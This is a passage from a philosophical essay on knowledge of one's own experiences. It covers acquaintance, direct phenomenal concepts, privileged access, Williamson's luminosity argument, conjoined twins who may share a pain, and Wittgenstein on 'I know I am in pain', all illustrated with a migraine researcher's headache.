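Chisholm later required only that the state be evident to someone who considers whether they are in it, which allows for people who are too busy to notice. "I seem to see a crescent" meets this definition, but "There is a crescent on the wall" does not, because it could be true while everyone in the house was asleep. Haghdoost can explain how he knows that the wall is white by mentioning how it looks. If someone asks how he knows that his head hurts, he can only repeat that it hurts, which Chisholm thought was a perfectly good answer.

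This kind of evidence is unusual, but it supports an ordinary sort of conclusion. It becomes evident to Haghdoost that his head hurts, and anyone he tells can know that too. Chisholm also counted thinking and believing as self-presenting, so the definition is not limited to feelings. By his account, first-person knowledge differs from third-person knowledge in its source and probably in its security, but its object and form may be the same.

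### Pain and heat

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) offers a reason to think that sensations are special. Heat is the motion of molecules, and people identify it by the sensation it causes in them. The heat and the sensation do not always occur together. A man with a fever can feel cold in a warm room, and a stove would still be hot if nobody had ever lived to feel it. But anything that feels like pain is pain, and there is no pain that nobody feels. This leads to the common view that a sensation is the way it seems.

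Kripke used the contrast between heat and pain to argue against the view that pain is identical with a brain process. The contrast also explains why Meinong did not need anything to stand in for an experience. A person feels heat through a sensation that is distinct from the heat, but pain is itself a sensation, so the person feels it directly.

However, "the pain seems to throb" can mean either that the pain feels throbbing or that the patient judges it to be throbbing. Kripke's point is convincing about the feeling, but it doesn't follow that the judgement is correct.

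David Armstrong denied that we are aware of our own minds without any intermediary. He took introspection to be a "self-scanning process", in which the brain monitors its own states and forms representations of them, so that a pain causes the awareness of it in the ordinary way. He accepted that a scanner could in principle be connected to somebody else's mind and give direct awareness of that person's states. If he was right, first-person access is private only because of how people are wired, and a headache specialist with the right cable could have it to her patients' headaches. If her own head did not hurt, she would have gained a very good instrument, but it is hard to believe that she would know what Haghdoost found out. If it did hurt, the cable would simply have given her a headache of her own.

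### Acquaintance

Russell called this direct awareness acquaintance. By his 1912 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, it does not depend on "any knowledge of truths". People know everything else by description. For example, nobody alive has met Jack the Ripper, so people can think of him only as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. Before his attack, Haghdoost knew migraine aura by description, as the disturbance that patients draw and that spreading depression probably causes.

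Acquaintance in Russell's sense needs no concepts, but it is a real relation, so it requires an object that exists, just as kicking requires something to kick. Philosophers therefore test for it by asking whether a person could be in the same state if the supposed object did not exist. There was no crescent on Haghdoost's wall, so he was acquainted only with his own visual experience.

Most defenders of acquaintance think it is too basic to define, so they explain it with examples. In one that suits headaches well, a person in pain becomes absorbed in a conversation, stops noticing the pain for a while, and then notices it again. Suppose the pain continued throughout. Richard Fumerton says that acquaintance is the relation that stopped and started again. Laurence BonJour thinks that awareness is built into the pain, so only the person's attention lapsed. The patient cannot settle the matter,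 because she did not notice the pain during that period and can only guess that it continued.

Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance when she leaves the room. On his view, as Cath reports it, being acquainted with an experience means having it and noticing it, and knowing what it is like requires nothing more. Mary is then like someone who has read every biography of a politician and then meets him. This comparison leaves open why meeting him should count as knowledge. People do say they know a politician after meeting him, but by then they have usually learned some truths about him as well.

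### How a concept could contain a feeling

William James argued in 1884 that knowing a mental state requires both being in direct contact with it and classifying it, for example as pain or as coldness. Anyone who thinks that acquaintance produces knowledge therefore has to explain how contact with a state leads to knowing what kind of state it is.

Gertler and Chalmers have given similar explanations. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler starts by asking readers to pinch themselves gently.

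1. The pinch produces a sensation with a certain quality.
2. The person attends to that quality, and not to the skin or the fingers.
3. Attention singles the quality out, much as a pointing finger singles out a desk. Ernest Sosa called selective attention "the index finger of the mind".
4. The person thinks "I am now experiencing *this* quality", and "this" refers to the quality because she is attending to it.

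A man who points at a desk might mean the desk, its colour or the scratch on its lid, and his companion has to know which sort of thing he intends. Gertler thinks that a person needs no such knowledge to pick out a feeling by attending to it. In her analysis, the thought contains the sensation, could not occur without it, and refers to it by containing it. Katalin Balog has a comparable account, which people often explain by analogy with quotation, where the name of a word includes the word itself. Chalmers says that the person takes up the quality into the concept, and he calls the result a direct phenomenal concept.

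A thought of this sort cannot be false, since it could not exist without the quality. But "I am here" cannot be false either, and it does not help a lost walker. Chalmers can answer that the walker can think "here" without knowing what sort of place she is in, whereas someone whose concept contains a quality grasps which quality it is. That person can then use the concept in thoughts that could be false. Mary can think that ripe tomatoes cause *this* quality in other people, and a migraine researcher can think that her patients have been feeling something like *this*.

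If the account is right, it meets James's demand, but only just. The person has classified her feeling, but under a concept she formed from the feeling itself, which doesn't group it with anything she has felt before. Her knowledge is still propositional, but it differs from a colleague's in the concept involved and in how she acquired it.

### Knowledge without belief

Some philosophers think that knowledge begins one step earlier than Gertler and Chalmers say. In Matt Duncan's *Knowledge of things* (2020), a man walks into a restaurant and at once knows of tables, colours, an uneven chair and a stain on the waiter's apron. Duncan argues that some of this knowledge consists in awareness of the things, not in beliefs about them: "Seeing isn't believing, but it is knowing." Emad Atiq's *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* (2021) makes the same claim about the qualities people perceive.

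This revives a view that Russell seems to have held. "Knowledge by acquaintance" can mean knowledge that acquaintance produces, or knowledge that consists in acquaintance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on acquaintance suggests that Russell may have confused the two. Kriegel, in *Knowledge-by-Acquaintance First*, thinks Russell clearly meant the second. On his definition, a person knows a thing by acquaintance if they know it, and knowing it neither entails nor is entailed by knowing any proposition. Kriegel admits that this defines acquaintance only by what it lacks. He also points out that many verbs, including "know", take a plain object as well as a "that" clause, and that no proposition, however long, would capture what a father means by "I love my son". The grammar proves little about knowledge, though, because "She knows the answer" also has a plain object, and what she knows is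 a truth.

Giustina, in *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, gives the fullest argument about experiences. She imagines explaining pain to someone with congenital analgesia, a rare condition in which people feel no physical pain. We could tell this person what causes pain and how it makes people behave, but no explanation would give them everything they would learn from feeling pain once. Chalmers thinks the pain would let them form a new belief. Giustina prefers the view that being acquainted with the pain would itself be the new knowledge.

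A direct phenomenal concept of pain gets its content from attention to the pain. So by the time a person has the concept, she already has the information she lacked before, in a form she can use in thinking and acting.

Giustina also thinks that experience carries more detail than concepts do, and she explains this with a distinction from Fred Dretske. A text message can convey that somebody has smashed the kitchen window, but a photograph also shows which pane is broken and how badly. Applying a concept is like sending the message, while being acquainted with a feeling is like having the photograph.

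Her third reason is a thought experiment about creatures that have feelings and can attend to them but cannot form beliefs. If one of them has had a certain feeling and another has not, the first seems to know something that the second does not. Since neither has any beliefs, the difference cannot be in their propositional knowledge.

The argument from order shows that acquaintance comes before belief, but things can come before knowledge without being knowledge. A detective may have all the evidence and not yet know who did it. The example of the creatures is more persuasive, because it does seem wrong to say that they are as ignorant of pain as the analgesic is. Someone who thinks that all knowledge involves belief will reply that the creatures have merely been in pain. Giustina says her fundamental claim is that acquaintance is by itself an epistemic gain, whether or not one calls it knowledge.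 That claim is hard to deny, so part of the dispute is only about the word "knowledge". Pallagrosi and Cortesi (2023), in *The Stalemate Between Causal and Constitutive Accounts of Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, call the contest between Chalmers and Giustina a stalemate. The idea that acquaintance is knowledge has nevertheless gained ground since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge lists Jacopo Pallagrosi, for a 2025 paper, and Duncan, for his book *Present to the Mind* (2026), among its recent defenders.

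Memory is a harder case for Giustina. If an evil demon gave someone who has never felt pain a false memory of it, that person would seem to know what pain is like without ever having been acquainted with it. Giustina replies that the memory would have to reproduce the feel of pain, so the person would be acquainted with pain after all. But remembering a headache does not usually hurt. If a painless memory is enough for knowing what pain is like, that knowledge does not require acquaintance with anything painful.

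Defenders of this view can answer James that knowing a feeling does not require classifying it. Early critics of Russell had already objected to this claim. Kriegel recounts that Dawes Hicks denied in 1917 that people ever have the wholly passive awareness Russell described, since even the crudest sensing involves "discriminating and comparing". Two years later, Beatrice Edgell argued that such awareness would not be knowledge even if it existed.

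### Sellars on the given

Wilfrid Sellars made the best-known case for Edgell's conclusion in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He attacked the idea that experience simply gives people knowledge that can serve as a foundation for the rest of what they know. He thought that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", among the things that people justify and use to justify others. Kriegel reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

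1. A mental state is knowledge only if it can justify something or have a justification itself.
2. Acquaintance cannot have a justification. Nobody asks by what right a person has a headache.
3. A state can justify a belief only if it represents things as being one way and not another.
4. Acquaintance does not do this, since it applies no concepts.
5. So acquaintance is not knowledge.

The dispute is over the third premise. In its favour, Kriegel compares a speaker who asserts that the table is brown with one who blurts out "brown table". The assertion, unlike the blurt, may give a listener a reason to believe something. But he thinks that a state can also justify a belief by presenting what makes the belief true. In his phrase, it justifies by showing and not by telling. A woman who believes that her head hurts, and is acquainted with the hurting, needs no further premise to justify her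 belief.

Kriegel uses a counterexample to show that being acquainted with what makes a belief true is not enough to justify it. Sam has a disorder that makes her always believe she is sad. Today she is sad and is acquainted with her sadness, but she is tired and mistakes it for irritability. She still believes she is sad, but only because of the disorder, so her acquaintance with the sadness does not justify the belief. Kriegel therefore also requires a link between the acquaintance and the belief, for instance that the person would not have held the belief without the acquaintance.

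Fumerton thinks a link is not enough. The person must also be acquainted with the thought and with its correspondence to the fact, since otherwise the truth of her belief would be an accident from her point of view. Kriegel objects that if acquaintance never presents a thing *as* anything, being acquainted with a correspondence will not help her recognise it as one. If the recognition is a further belief, as it seems to be for BonJour, then that belief needs its own justification, and so on without end. Kriegel's simpler requirement avoids the regress, but it allows a person's belief to have a justification she does not appreciate.

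Even if Kriegel is right, he has removed an obstacle to counting acquaintance as knowledge but has not shown that it is knowledge. The first premise gives only a minimum requirement for what knowledge can do, and other states also meet it. Many philosophers think that visual experiences justify beliefs without being knowledge. Atiq (2026), in *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, lists further things that people expect of knowledge, such as being a cognitive achievement. A headache that comes on by itself hardly looks like an achievement. Giustina suggests that attention supplies what is missing, because a person can attend to a feeling well or badly, just as she can form a belief with or without good reason. She calls the suggestion sketchy, but it is the right sort of answer, since patients do differ in how carefully they attend to their symptoms.

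### The speckled hen

Gilbert Ryle put a puzzle to A. J. Ayer that Chisholm made famous in a 1942 paper. A man glances at a speckled hen in good light and can see 48 speckles. He cannot say that there are 48, and if he guesses correctly, he still does not know it. Yet all the speckles are in his visual experience, and he is as directly aware of that experience as he could be. If the hen had three speckles, he would know the number at once. Sosa has pressed the question of what makes the difference, since the man seems equally acquainted with both experiences.

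One response is to deny that the man's experience contains exactly 48 speckles. Perhaps it represents only "many", as a newspaper can report a large crowd without giving an exact number. This is possible, but it means that people do not see all the detail they think they see, which is odd for a believer in direct awareness to accept.

Fumerton can say that the man is acquainted with the speckles and with the thought that there are 48, but not with the correspondence between them. When there are only three speckles, he is acquainted with the correspondence too. This gives the right verdict in both cases, but it comes close to just saying that he can tell in one case and not in the other.

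Gertler and Chalmers can explain this case more easily. The man's attention lets him think that his experience is speckled like *this*, and he knows that it is. His concept of the look does not include a number, so he does not learn that there are 48 speckles. Duncan and Giustina can give a similar explanation without the concept, on which he knows the speckled look just as he may know a neighbour well without knowing her height.

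These are good replies, but they limit what a person can learn from acquaintance alone. Some auras are zigzags with many small angles. A patient who watches one for 20 minutes may be acquainted with all of it and still be unable to tell her doctor how many angles it had or whether they were sharper on the left. To answer, she would have to count and compare the angles while the aura lasted, as she would with marks on a page.

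### Whether an experience could misrepresent itself

All these accounts assume that experiences have a felt quality the person can be acquainted with. Illusionists deny this and hold that it only seems to people that they have states with felt qualities. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates an experience from the subject's awareness of what it is like and argues that believers in felt qualities cannot reconcile the two.

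Shabasson asks the reader to imagine a chamber that makes a person's awareness of her experience wrong for ten minutes. On one setting, she has an excruciating experience, but her awareness presents it as delightful, and she remembers it that way afterwards. On the other, she has a delightful experience that her awareness presents as agony. Shabasson bets that most people would choose the first setting, where everything seems delightful. If so, the underlying experience makes no difference to what the ten minutes are like, and a theory doesn't need to include it.

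This is a serious difficulty for Armstrong, whose scanner could in principle report a pain as a pleasure. It is not a difficulty for those who believe in acquaintance, because they deny that the chamber is possible. BonJour holds that the awareness is part of the pain, and Gertler that the thought contains the pain, so nobody could reverse one without changing the other. Shabasson accepts that they would reject the chamber, but he argues separately that their picture is incoherent too. He also distrusts the intuition behind it, that if an afterimage seems red to someone, it is red, because strong intuitions have often turned out wrong and experiments show that people make surprising mistakes about their current experiences.

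The mistakes matter less than he suggests, since most acquaintance theorists agree that people form false beliefs about what they feel, and claim only that a belief cannot be false when it picks out the feeling by attention alone. It is harder to settle by argument whether there are any felt qualities to attend to, because each side assumes what the other denies. Galen Strawson, who thinks that to seem to feel pain is to be in pain, has called illusionism the silliest claim ever made. An illusionist will answer that Strawson has confused feeling pain with judging that one feels it. If illusionism is true, no concept can contain a felt quality, so there are no direct phenomenal concepts. A researcher who falls ill would still enter a state that her healthy colleagues are not in, much as Jackson later supposed, but she would be wrong about what made it remarkable.

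### One ache, step by step

Suppose a headache researcher who has never had a migraine is arguing with a colleague when a dull ache begins behind her right eye, and she is too absorbed to notice it. Fumerton would say that she is not yet acquainted with the ache. BonJour would say that she is aware of it without attending to it. On Chisholm's 1977 definition, it is already evident to her that she has an ache, which seems too generous. On his later version, this is evident only once she considers whether she has one. Giustina leaves open whether inattentive awareness could ever be knowledge.

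When the colleague leaves, she notices the ache but has not yet named it. On Conee's view, she now knows what the ache is like. On Duncan and Giustina's view, she knows the ache itself, and Kriegel would add that she does not yet know it *as* an ache, or as anything else.

A researcher who has fallen ill with the disease she studies attends to an ache and thinks that it feels like *this*. According to Gertler and Chalmers, she now knows the ache for the first time, because she has a true thought about it.

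She then thinks that the feeling is a pain and that it throbs. James would allow that she now has knowledge, since she has classified the feeling. Sellars would also want her to be able to defend the classification, for example by knowing that she is generally reliable when she calls something a pain. An illusionist could agree that she knows she is in the state people call pain, but deny that there was any special quality for her to notice earlier.

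The light from the window begins to bother a migraine researcher. She runs through the diagnostic criteria and concludes that she is probably having a migraine. If she is right, everyone except an outright sceptic will agree that this is knowledge by description.

Duncan and Chalmers agree about nearly everything that happens to her, but disagree about whether noticing the ache is already knowledge or only makes knowledge possible. Noticing it arguably gives her something, since a dog with a headache is in a different position from an animal that has never felt pain. But people in her situation must be reporting more than this, because a state that applies no concepts is neither true nor false and so cannot conflict with an earlier belief. Haghdoost said that he had never truly understood migraine, and Susan Barry told Sacks that she had been wrong about stereo vision. They were correcting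 earlier beliefs, which required at least a thought of the form "it is like *this*, and I had supposed it was like that".

Acquaintance needs an existing object, so when the ache stops the next morning, she is no longer acquainted with it. If her knowledge consisted in acquaintance, she has lost that knowledge too. The same problem arises for Chalmers with a concept that contains the ache, which he distinguishes from a "standing" phenomenal concept that outlasts the experience. When she next sees a patient, she will have to rely on a standing concept and her memory of the ache.

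## Whether people know their own experiences more securely than anyone else can

While the researcher's ache lasts, she seems better placed than anyone else to know about it. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, William Alston (1971) described a common but contested view that people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings is fundamentally different from other people's knowledge of them, and superior to it. He pointed out that the view varies with the kind of superiority its defenders mean. Some versions would make first-person knowledge very unusual but are probably false, while others are probably true but leave only a difference of degree.

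### What "privileged access" can mean

The boldest version of this view is that people are infallible about their own experiences. A person is infallible about her pains if she cannot believe she is in pain unless she is. A separate claim is that pain is self-intimating, meaning that she cannot be in pain without knowing it. Neither claim implies the other. A smoke alarm that goes off only when there is a fire may still miss some fires, and one that detects every fire may also go off for burnt toast.

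The claim that people cannot be wrong about their own experiences fails for beliefs they pick up from others. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, a friend hides her own anger by accusing a woman of being angry, and the woman wrongly believes it because the friend is usually reliable. Defenders therefore limit the claim to beliefs that come from introspection, but Paul Churchland argued that it fails there too. In his example, interrogators briefly press a hot iron against a captured spy's back 19 times, then secretly use an ice cube the next time. Churchland thinks the spy will at first believe he is in pain. The example is not decisive, because expecting pain might make the ice cube hurt. In another of his cases, which does not depend on expectation, someone loses all sense of touch and pain when young and regains it 50 years later. That person could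 hardly identify every new sensation at once without a mistake.

Self-intimation fails because distraction can keep people from noticing their pain, as it kept the researcher from noticing her ache at first. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that a person in pain is always in a position to know it, so that nothing would stop her from knowing it if she considered the question. Timothy Williamson calls conditions with this property luminous.

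The more modest claim is that self-knowledge is more secure than perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers explain this by saying that errors can enter through the causal gap between a perceptual state and its object, and that there is no such gap between a person and her own sensation. Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees. He suspects that people's judgements about the world largely drive their judgements about their experience, and that the judgements about the world are more secure.

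Whether people know their own minds more securely than others do is a separate question from how they know them, and Alex Byrne uses different terms for the two. "Privileged access" is his term for the claim that people's beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge, and "peculiar access" is his term for the claim that they acquire those beliefs in a special way. Either could be true without the other. A patient who has kept a diary of her attacks for years probably knows better than anyone how often they come, although a nurse could have kept the same diary. A man with the only key to an unlit cellar has a way of finding out what is in it that nobody else has, but he may be wrong about most of it.

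In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on self-knowledge, Jongepier and Strijbos (2015) distinguish both of these from first-person authority. When someone sincerely says that she feels drowsy, other people accept it without asking for evidence. Perhaps they do so because she knows best, but there might be another explanation. Richard Moran imagines someone who has complete and accurate information about all her mental states, as if by telepathy. He argues that she would still lack something, because she would not be making up her own mind. This is plausible for beliefs and intentions, which people settle by thinking, but it does not apply to headaches, which people don't decide to have.

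### A migraine that fades over 30 hours

In *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), Williamson describes a constant temptation to suppose there is some realm in which nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought one's own mind was such a realm. Williamson's best-known argument against the idea, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concerns someone who feels cold at dawn and warms very slowly until noon. He holds that the same reasoning applies to a pain that gradually subsides.

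Suppose that Haghdoost's headache faded evenly over 30 hours, and that he stayed awake and attended to it the whole time. In each of the 1,800 one-minute steps, the headache lost 1/1,800 of its original strength, far too little for him to notice. The argument has four premises.

1. At minute 0, he is in pain.
2. At minute 1,800, he is not in pain.
3. If he is in a position to know at a given minute that he is in pain, he is still in pain one minute later.
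4. Pain is luminous. If he is in pain at a given minute, he is in a position to know it at that minute.

He is in pain at minute 0, by premise 1. He is therefore in a position to know it, by premise 4, so he is in pain at minute 1, by premise 3. The same two premises then imply that he is in pain at minute 2. Repeating this step for all 1,800 minutes implies that he is in pain at minute 1,800, which contradicts premise 2. Premises 1 and 2 only describe the case, so premise 3 or premise 4 must be false. Williamson rejects premise 4.

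He keeps premise 3 on the grounds that a belief does not count as knowledge if it could easily have been false. Suppose that minute 1,500 is the last at which the feeling counts as pain, and that afterwards it is only a faint pressure. At minute 1,501, Haghdoost's head feels almost exactly as it did before, and he is almost as confident that it hurts, but now he is wrong. His belief a minute earlier was true, but it could easily have been false, so he was not in a position to know it.

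Premise 3 is weaker than the similar-looking premise in the ancient puzzle of the heap, that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. The corresponding premise here would be that if he is in pain at one minute, he is in pain at the next, and that leads to absurdity on its own. Premise 3 applies only if he can know that he is in pain, so it leads to absurdity only in combination with luminosity.

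Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, accepts that knowledge has to be safe from error but thinks Williamson has the wrong kind of safety in mind. Suppose a man guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. What he believes is true and could not have been false, yet he does not know it. Weatherson concludes that the belief itself has to be safe, and the man's is not, because the same brain state could easily have been the false belief that the answer was 338.

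Weatherson then supposes that, in some people, feeling pain is itself a kind of belief that one is in pain. When the pain stops, that belief stops or changes, so it does not become false at minute 1,501. It is therefore safe even at minute 1,500, and premise 3 fails. Berker (2008) similarly objects in *Luminosity Regained* that Williamson's argument works only if feelings and beliefs about them can diverge radically even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant.

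A defender of Williamson can answer that human beliefs are not so finely tuned. Someone disposed to believe that his head hurts will still believe it when his head feels nearly the same. This is an empirical claim, and it seems right about the beliefs a patient would report to a doctor. Weatherson partly agrees. He thinks that people can also form separate judgements about their feelings, and that Williamson may well be right about those. He considers it an open question whether anyone has the other kind of belief.

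Duncan concedes more in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, granting that being in pain is not luminous, but he argues that some beliefs about experience cannot be false. Suppose that Haghdoost attends to his headache at minute 1,500, forms a direct phenomenal concept of exactly how it feels, and thinks that his head feels *F*. A minute later the feeling has changed slightly, so his head no longer feels *F*. Premise 3 is therefore false if one replaces "in pain" with "feeling *F*". Yet Haghdoost has made no mistake, because the concept contained the feeling and disappeared with it. He also could not have mistaken the feeling for a slightly different one, *G*, at minute 1,500, because he would have to be feeling *G* to have that concept. Duncan answers the worry that such a belief is trivial by arguing that an omniscient God could not have a false belief either, yet God's beliefs would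 not all be trivial.

If people have such concepts, the reply works, but it protects very little. When a doctor asks whether the headache has gone, Haghdoost has to judge whether the remaining feeling is still a pain. Duncan accepts that people classify their feelings imperfectly, but says the resulting belief is still better grounded than one that rests on somebody else's word. His example of the second kind is a man who learns that he is cold because a friend points at his goosebumps and tells him he is freezing.

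If Williamson is right, Haghdoost lacks knowledge of his pain only near the point where it ends. A colleague watching him squint at the television would probably be unsure for hours. Each has a margin within which he cannot know, but Haghdoost's is much narrower. His knowledge is therefore more secure than his colleague's, but the difference is one of degree. Only beliefs such as Duncan's would be secure in a different way.

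### How people find out what they are feeling

If first-person knowledge of experience differs in kind from other knowledge, the difference may lie in how people acquire it. Theories of introspection disagree about how unusual this method is, and some of them account for knowledge of beliefs much better than knowledge of pains.

Ryle saw the least difference between knowing one's own mind and knowing someone else's. He thought people overhear their own silent monologues much as they overhear other people's talk. He admitted that nobody can overhear someone else's silent monologue, but he thought this limited what a person can hear and didn't change how they find things out. However, a person can notice a headache, like Haghdoost's crescent, without any behaviour to observe or words to overhear. This objection is stronger for pain than for belief, because people do sometimes discover what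 they believe from how they act. Ryle could answer it with his view that people who say they are in pain are usually asking for something, not reporting a finding.

Peter Carruthers proposes that people use a single "mindreading" system on themselves and on others. The system probably evolved for social purposes, and it interprets sensory information in light of the circumstances. Krista Lawlor, who also thinks that people learn their desires by interpretation, gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". Katherine has to work out whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming, perhaps by imagining a newborn and noticing that this makes her happy. On this view, she knows her own mind better than her friends do mainly because she has more evidence, including her feelings and her inner speech.

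Moran objects that a person who has to infer her own attitudes is alienated from them. Lawlor's supporters can reply that people are sometimes in that position, and some psychological research suggests that vividly imagining a situation helps people detect motives they were not conscious of. Jongepier and Strijbos point out that a belief can seem immediate and still result from an unconscious inference, so self-knowledge could involve interpretation even if it does not feel that way. These arguments have little bearing on pain, because Carruthers accepts that people can recognise raw sensations without interpreting them. Quassim Cassam is more cautious, noting that even knowing a basic sensation can take effort.

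Byrne's own theory starts from a remark by Gareth Evans that someone who asks himself whether he believes there will be a third world war thinks about world politics rather than looking inward. Byrne turns this into a rule: from the premise that something is the case, infer that you believe it. Following the rule always produces a true belief about what one believes, because people infer only from premises they believe. The rule works only for oneself, since the fact that it is snowing is no guide to whether anyone else believes it. It also requires no special inner faculty.

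Nishi Shah and David Velleman object that a person considering the question may form a new belief instead of discovering the one she already had. Byrne can reply that she still comes to know what she believes now, though this does not explain how she could know what she believed before. The objection concerns beliefs, since considering whether one has a headache does not normally cause one. Byrne extends his account to sensations, but Haghdoost's aura is a difficult case for it. Haghdoost knew that he seemed to see a crescent. Once he suspected a migraine, he presumably did not think that there was a crescent on the wall, so he could not have inferred his experience from that premise. A supporter of Byrne would have to say that some part of Haghdoost's mind still took the crescent to be there.

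Armstrong compared introspection to a scanner that is private only because of its wiring. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if introspection were like a sense, a rational person could lack it, as people can lack sight. Such a person would watch herself taking aspirin without grasping that she was in pain, which Shoemaker thinks is impossible. Amy Kind replied that even if all rational creatures can know their own states, this does not show how they do it, and they might do it by scanning. Her reply seems right. Although the aspirin example concerns pain, Shoemaker's explanation that self-knowledge comes with rationality is more convincing for belief, since a lack of reasoning does not seem to make infants and dogs unaware of their pains.

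Acquaintance theorists hold that only the person who has a pain can have a thought that contains it, so exclusive access to the pain is not just a result of how nervous systems happen to be connected. Critics object that the theory covers too little. Believing that there is lemonade in the refrigerator, for example, consists partly in being disposed to go there when one wants some, and nobody can find a disposition by attending to a momentary feeling. David Pitt replies that people know directly what they are thinking, and that the best explanation is that thoughts have a distinctive feel. Even if he is wrong, the objection does not affect the theory's account of pain.

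Several philosophers now think that people use different methods to know different kinds of mental states. If so, a person may know her desires by interpreting herself, her beliefs by applying Byrne's rule, and her headache in some other way. For the headache, the remaining plausible accounts are Armstrong's and the acquaintance theory, which differ on whether anyone else could have the same access to it.

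### Two sisters and one pain

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins, attached at the head. Each has her own two cerebral hemispheres, but a neural pathway connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to other parts of the brain. Susan Dominus described the twins in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011, when they were four. With her eyes covered, Krista seemed able to tell that a toy pony was in front of Tatiana. Tatiana, facing the other way, knew when and where someone was tickling Krista. One of them reportedly loved ketchup, while the other hated it and tried to scrape it off her own tongue when her sister was eating it. Dominus noted that no controlled study had confirmed these abilities.

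Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Introspective Misidentification*, describes two things that might be happening. The connection between the sisters' brains might produce a copy of Tatiana's experience in Krista's brain, so that there are two experiences and Krista knows about her sister's because her own matches it. Or there might be a single experience, in Tatiana's brain, which Krista can introspect through the connection. He argues only that the second case is logically possible and that, for all anyone knows, the laws of nature permit it.

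If there is only one experience, Krista could be wrong about whose it is, a mistake that many philosophers have thought impossible. Wittgenstein wrote in *The Blue Book* that it would be nonsensical to ask someone who complains of a headache, "are you sure it is you who have pains?" Shoemaker likewise held that people who introspect a mental state can misjudge what kind of state it is but not whose it is. In a distracted moment, though, Krista might think she was having an experience of a pony and be wrong only because the experience was her sister's. In principle, the same could happen with a pain.

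Langland-Hassan counts the pain Krista feels as Tatiana's alone, because it occurs in Tatiana's brain and because the connection might work so rarely and unpredictably that the experience never becomes properly integrated with the rest of Krista's mind. Many readers will reply that if Krista feels the pain, it is hers. He compares this to the touch of King Midas, since introspection would have the power to turn another person's mental state into one's own. His view has the odd consequence that people would have a duty to Krista to stop a pain that was not hers. He accepts this because he thinks what matters is whether someone feels a pain, not whether she owns it.

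This answer weakens his case for a single owner. If feeling a pain is what matters, it seems simpler to say that the sisters share it. But exclusive access fails on that interpretation too, because two people would have first-person access to the same pain. An acquaintance theorist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that two people could separately introspect one experience, for example by holding, with BonJour, that awareness is part of the pain. Langland-Hassan assumes that introspection and its object can be distinct, and he admits that he may not persuade readers who think this logically impossible.

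According to Langland-Hassan's argument, the headache specialist with a cable into her patient's brain might feel a headache that is still the patient's. Even then, she would learn what the headache is like only by feeling it herself. This requirement doesn't limit how many people can feel the same headache. Normally only one person can, and human anatomy is enough to explain why.

### Whether "I know I am in pain" reports any knowledge

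All these theories assume there is knowledge to explain. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein denied that it makes sense for a person to say he knows he is in pain, except perhaps as a joke. A wife can come to know that her husband has a headache, because she could doubt it and had to find out. The husband cannot doubt it, so Wittgenstein thought that "I know" adds nothing to "I am in pain".

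In his argument about private language, Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which no public word describes and no outward sign accompanies. When the man writes "S" again some days later, he has only his own impression to go by in judging whether the sensation is the same. In that case, Wittgenstein wrote, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and it makes no sense to talk of being right. People can use the word "pain" correctly because they learn it along with public signs such as wincing and lying down.

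A migraine diary is not private in this sense, because the patient uses public words and a doctor can question her entries by comparing them with the tablets she took and the hours she spent in bed. The argument is a greater threat to thoughts of the form "it feels like *this*". Gertler and Chalmers can reply that, during the headache, a person uses the concept only while the feeling is there to fix what it means. Haghdoost might later think that a patient's gloom feels as his did, and the lasting concept he would need for that thought is harder to defend. He could check his memory of the crescent against published pictures, but there is no picture of the gloom. He can say that people trust many memories that nobody will ever check. A follower of Wittgenstein will answer that in those cases something would at least count as a check.

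Armstrong raised the related objection that "If you can't be wrong, then you can't be right either." This counts only against infallibility, and Williamson's argument helps answer it. If Haghdoost can still believe he is in pain at minute 1,501, when he no longer is, he can be wrong, so the objection gives no reason to deny that he knows he is in pain at minute 10. The twins also cast doubt on Wittgenstein's claim, because Krista might have good reason to wonder whose pain she was feeling.

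Wittgenstein also suggested that saying "I am in pain" works much like groaning. On the simplest version of this view, which philosophers call expressivism, the sentence is neither true nor false. This is hard to believe, because if Haghdoost says "I am in pain" and a colleague says "He is in pain", they seem to agree, and the colleague's statement is true or false.

Dorit Bar-On's version avoids this problem. She holds that the sentence expresses the pain directly, as a groan does, and also truly describes the speaker. Because it comes straight from the pain, without a judgement in between, others presume it is true. She thinks it can also express knowledge, and that the pain itself may be what justifies it. Lucy Campbell also offers an explanation of the knowledge. On her account, to know a fact is to be able to respond to it rationally, so a man who turns off the television because his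 head hurts shows that he knows it hurts. But a dog with a headache might also leave a noisy room. Campbell therefore has to explain why the man's response is rational and the dog's is a mere reaction, without assuming the knowledge she set out to explain.

Expressivism explains well why a person who is in pain now has special authority about it, since only he can express that pain. On this view, the asymmetry lies in what people can do with the sentence "I am in pain", so others can still know the same truth. Expressivism is less helpful with what Haghdoost wrote about migraine after his attack was over, because by then he had no pain to express.

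## Learning that the patient is oneself

An ill researcher can learn something about herself without feeling anything new. A doctor who reads that she has a tumour may feel just as she did a minute earlier, but she now knows something that will change what she does for months.

### The pathologist's own slide

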